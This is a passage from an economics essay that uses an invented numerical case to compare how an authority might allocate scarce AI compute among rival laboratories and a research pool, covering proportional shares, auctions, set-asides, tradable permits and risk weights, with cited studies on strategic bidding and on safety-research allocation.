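|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to honest requests | 40 | 32 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 4,240 | 0 |
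| The same, but C claims 300 | 20 | 16 | 50 | 4 | 10 | 2,920 | 0 |
| Equal shares, up to each request | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 20 | 0 | 4,100 | 0 |
| Auction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,600 | 3,000 |
| Auction in which A pays to shut out B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| The same, with a limit of 60 units per bidder | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,600 | 3,000 |
| Auction with 20 units reserved for research | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4,700 | 3,200 |
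| Free permits, then trade | 60 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4,640 | 0 |
| Permit auction with a risk weight of 1.5 on A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3,600 | 3,333 |

Total value counts what the computing is worth, not who pays for it, because payments only move money from one party to another.

### Sharing by request

Honest requests add up to 250, so the authority fills 40% of each. These shares are worth 2,000 to A, 1,280 to B, 600 to C and 360 to research.

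If C claims 300 units, requests add up to 500, and the authority fills 20% of each. C receives 60 units, uses 50 and leaves 10 idle. Its value rises from 600 to 1,100, while everyone else's falls by half. C could have received the 50 units it can use by claiming 200, but it can't be sure what the others will request. If C returned its 10 idle units and the authority shared them among the others in the same way, total value would recover to 3,375.

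Inflated requests do the most damage when only some applicants make them. If all three laboratories triple their requests and the research pool does not inflate its own, total value barely changes (about 4,225), but the research pool receives fewer than 3 units instead of 8.

*An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) studies shops that order from a supplier with too little stock. Under proportional sharing, there may be no set of orders that every shop would leave unchanged. A shop can then justify any order above its real need. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* predicts that orders grow as the number of buyers falls or the supplier's capacity shrinks, which suggests that requests would be especially inflated in a severe shortage among a few laboratories.

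Equal shares avoid this problem. The authority gives every applicant the same amount, except that nobody receives more than it requested. Research gets its 20 units and each laboratory gets 26⅔, whether C claims 50 or 300. The total is 4,100, or 140 less than proportional sharing would achieve if everyone were honest. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) shows that no rule that makes buyers order honestly can also maximise their combined profit.

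Honesty under equal shares also depends on claims being easy to document. C gains nothing by proving that it needs more than 27 units, so if each additional unit takes work to document, C will document only 27. The authority then can't tell how large the shortage is. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) finds that both equal and proportional shares can produce truthful claims only if making a true claim costs nothing.

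Proportional sharing could still beat an honest auction if C bid far less than its work was worth to society. C's 20 units would have to be worth more than 48 each instead of 30. A start-up without access to finance might bid this low, but the authority would need evidence beyond the start-up's own request.

### Selling to the highest bidders

In the auction, each winner pays the highest losing bid for every unit. A bids 50 per unit for 60 units and B bids 40 per unit for 40 units, which together use the whole supply. C's bid of 30 is the highest losing bid, so A and B pay 30 per unit. Total value is only 100 below the maximum, because B uses 20 units that would each be worth 5 more in research.

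This result assumes that everyone bids honestly. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) shows that large bidders in this type of auction generally have reason to understate their demand, as Mannesmann and T-Mobil did in Germany.

Suppose A asks for only 45 units and B for only 25. C now wins the 30 units it values at 30 each, and the price falls to the highest losing bid, which is C's bid of 10. A's profit rises from 1,200 to 1,800 and B's from 400 to 750. If either asked for one more unit, it would take that unit from C and push the price back to 30, so neither gains by changing its request alone. Revenue falls from 3,000 to 1,000. Total value falls to 4,150, less than under proportional sharing with honest requests.

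A and B would each have to expect the other to hold back. Charging winners their own bids might help, but Ausubel and colleagues find that neither pricing rule is always better for efficiency or revenue.

### When A wants to shut out B

A now gains another 25 per unit if B gets no compute. This is foreclosure value, so it adds to A's bids but not to total value. A bids 75 for its first 60 units and 45 for the other 40, which beats B's bid of 40 on every unit. The authority collects 1,000 more than before, but total value falls by 800 because 40 units go to A's work, worth 20 per unit, instead of B's, worth 40.

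A earns 3,800 from its own work and 2,500 from B's absence, and pays 4,000, for a profit of 2,300. It would have made 1,200 by stopping at 60 units. The purchase is more profitable than stopping at 60 only if B's absence is worth more than 1,400 to A. If A gained 25 per unit on only the 40 units that B would have used, B's absence would be worth 1,000, and A would do better to stop at 60.

A limit of 60 units per bidder restores the original result only because A happens to have exactly 60 good uses. With a limit of 40, C would get 20 units and total value would be 4,200. If A could instead use all 100 units for work worth 50 each, it should win them all, and a limit of 60 would reduce total value from 5,000 to 4,600. The authority would see A outbid B for every unit whether A had 60 good uses or 100.

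The US Department of Justice (2013) suggested assuming that the leading companies' rivals would normally make the best use of new spectrum, unless there was compelling evidence that the leaders already used their own efficiently and still lacked capacity. An authority could apply the same test to A's existing chips.

Marx (2013), a former chief economist of the FCC, disagreed that letting every company bid freely created a risk of foreclosure, and argued that bidding limits reduce revenue. Verizon, a large company that such limits could have restricted, published her submission. In the invented case, the limit does reduce revenue, as she argued, from 4,000 to 3,000. But if A is paying to exclude B, some of that lost revenue came from harm to competition.

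### Reserving units for research

The authority gives the research pool 20 units for free and auctions the other 80. A wins 60 and B wins 20. B's unfilled bids at 40 now set the price, so the sale raises 3,200 even though the authority sells fewer units.

The higher revenue depends on B asking for all 40 units. If B asks for only 20, it still receives 20, but C's bid sets the price at 30. B's profit rises from zero to 200 and revenue falls to 2,400. Total value stays at 4,700 because the same users receive the same units.

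The reservation helps only if research is worth more than 40 per unit, since B would get that much value from the same compute. Reviewers have to estimate the value of research, and an error of a little over 10% would reverse the result. The authority also has to reserve the right quantity. If it reserves 40 units and the pool can use only 20, the other 20 stand idle and total value falls to 3,900.

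Evidence from timber sales is less favourable to reservations. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) estimates that restricting a US Forest Service sale to small businesses reduced efficiency by 17% and revenue by about 5%. Without the additional small firms that entered the restricted sales, efficiency would have fallen by 28% and revenue by 30%. A 6% subsidy for small firms' bids in every sale would have given them as much timber as the restricted sales did, while raising prices by 4% and the programme's efficiency by 2%.

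Small logging companies could pay close to what the timber was worth to them, whereas the research pool can't pay close to what the compute is worth to it. A credit would have to multiply the pool's bid by more than eight to beat B. The case for reserving units is therefore stronger here than it was for the loggers, which fits Weitzman's finding that rationing becomes more effective relative to prices as incomes become more unequal. A cash grant could do the same if it let the pool outbid B.

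### Free permits and trade

The authority issues free permits in proportion to honest requests, which gives A 40 permits, B 32, C 20 and research 8. A then buys C's 20 permits. Total value rises by 400, because A's work is worth 20 more per unit than C's.

B would pay 40 each for more permits, so A has to pay C at least that much. C therefore receives at least 800 for permits it got free, more than the 600 it could have earned by using them.

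Trade corrects most of the misallocation from false requests but makes false requests more profitable. If C claims 300, it receives 60 permits and sells them all to A and B for about 2,400. Total value after trade is 4,620, almost as high as with honest requests. An authority that judged the scheme only by how well the compute was used would miss C's threefold gain.

The research pool might also sell its 8 permits. They would fetch at most 320, less than the 360 its work is worth to society, but a university short of cash may prefer the money. Total value would then fall to 4,600. The authority could prevent this by making research permits non-transferable. If it also gave the pool 20 of them, trade among the laboratories would raise total value to its maximum of 4,700.

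Trading costs could reverse the advantage over simple sharing. If finding a partner, checking a buyer's safety record and moving the work cost more than 20 per unit, A and C would not trade and total value would stay at 4,240. *Photons = Tokens* describes trading costs in AI as substantial.

### A risk weight on A

The authority now auctions 100 permits and gives A a risk weight of 1.5, so A needs 1.5 permits for each unit it uses. A can therefore pay only 50/1.5, or 33⅓, per permit. B outbids A and takes 40 permits. A takes the other 60, which cover 40 units. Only 80 units are in use, and total value is 2,000 + 1,600 = 3,600.

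A's unfilled bids set the permit price at 33⅓, which leaves A with no profit. With a weight of 1, A would make a profit of 1,200, so it would pay up to that much to lower its weight to 1, either through better safeguards or through a favourable assessment.

Compared with the ordinary auction, the weight takes 20 units from A and reduces total value by 1,000. Unless it also leads A to become safer, it is worthwhile only if those units would have caused more than 50 in harm per unit.

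A smaller weight might not restrain A at all. At 1.2, A can pay 41⅔ per permit, which is still more than B can pay. A buys 72 permits and keeps all 60 of its units, while B's use falls from 40 units to 28. The weight reduces A's computing only above 1.25, the ratio of A's value to B's. An authority that doesn't know these values could restrict the safer laboratory by mistake.

If only A's use is dangerous, limiting A to 40 units in an ordinary auction would lose less value than the weight. C would get the 20 units A gave up, so total value would be 4,200. The limit would be worthwhile if each of A's lost units would have done more than 20 of harm. But A would gain only 400 from having the limit lifted, so it would have less reason to improve its safeguards. The weight makes more sense if the authority also wants to reduce total use.

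### Administration, cheating and harm

The table leaves out the cost of running each method. Reserving units for research adds 100 to the value of the ordinary auction, so it is worthwhile only if reviewing proposals and administering awards costs less than that. Trade in free permits adds 400 to the value of proportional sharing, so a registry and a market could cost up to 400 before they cancelled the gain.

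*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) describes an internal market at Google that allocates several hundred thousand accelerators for training. Managers give teams credits, software bids on the teams' behalf, and prices change about once a minute. This replaces negotiations over fixed quotas every quarter or half-year. For one popular chip, jobs occupied 93% of the market's supply on average, compared with 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. About 6% of the market's chips were running leftover work outside the company's priorities, compared with 33.5% in the conventional pool. The comparison was between two existing pools and was not an experiment, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

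The credits also let teams save for their busiest weeks, as the bidding tokens described earlier for public computers do. The one-year case does not include this benefit.

A team at Google could still game this system. Because teams pay only for jobs that run, it could raise prices for everyone else by bidding for a job too large to schedule. Sivan and colleagues note that company policy forbids staff from deliberately disrupting others. An authority dealing with rival laboratories would need to charge for the reservation itself or require a deposit.

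The risk weight also gives A, the laboratory that the authority trusts least, the strongest reason to hide its chips. A saves 1.5 × 33⅓ = 50 for every unit it hides, compared with 30 if its weight is 1. If inspectors catch one hidden unit in five, the fine has to exceed 250 per unit to deter hiding, instead of 150.

Of the omissions, harm is the hardest to estimate. The risk weight costs 1,000, or $1 billion, so it would break even if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the authority would have to rely on judgement.

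In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) gives an example of a fuller calculation, modelling a laboratory in the period between automating software work and building AI that surpasses top experts. The laboratory moves compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, and customers lose services equal to 11.5% of what they would have received during that period. If the chance of losing control of AI at full speed is 75%, the change reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures follow from an assumed scenario and are not estimates of the real danger.

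Gan also compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable. Taking it from research delays both better models and the point when the laboratory can turn its research chips over to customers. In his main scenario, taking it from customers is cheaper if they would receive more than 63.5% of the compute once that research ended. Otherwise, taking it from capability research is cheaper. In the invented case, the risk weight leaves 20 units idle. If the authority can verify how A uses them, it could let A run them without permits, but only for safety research.
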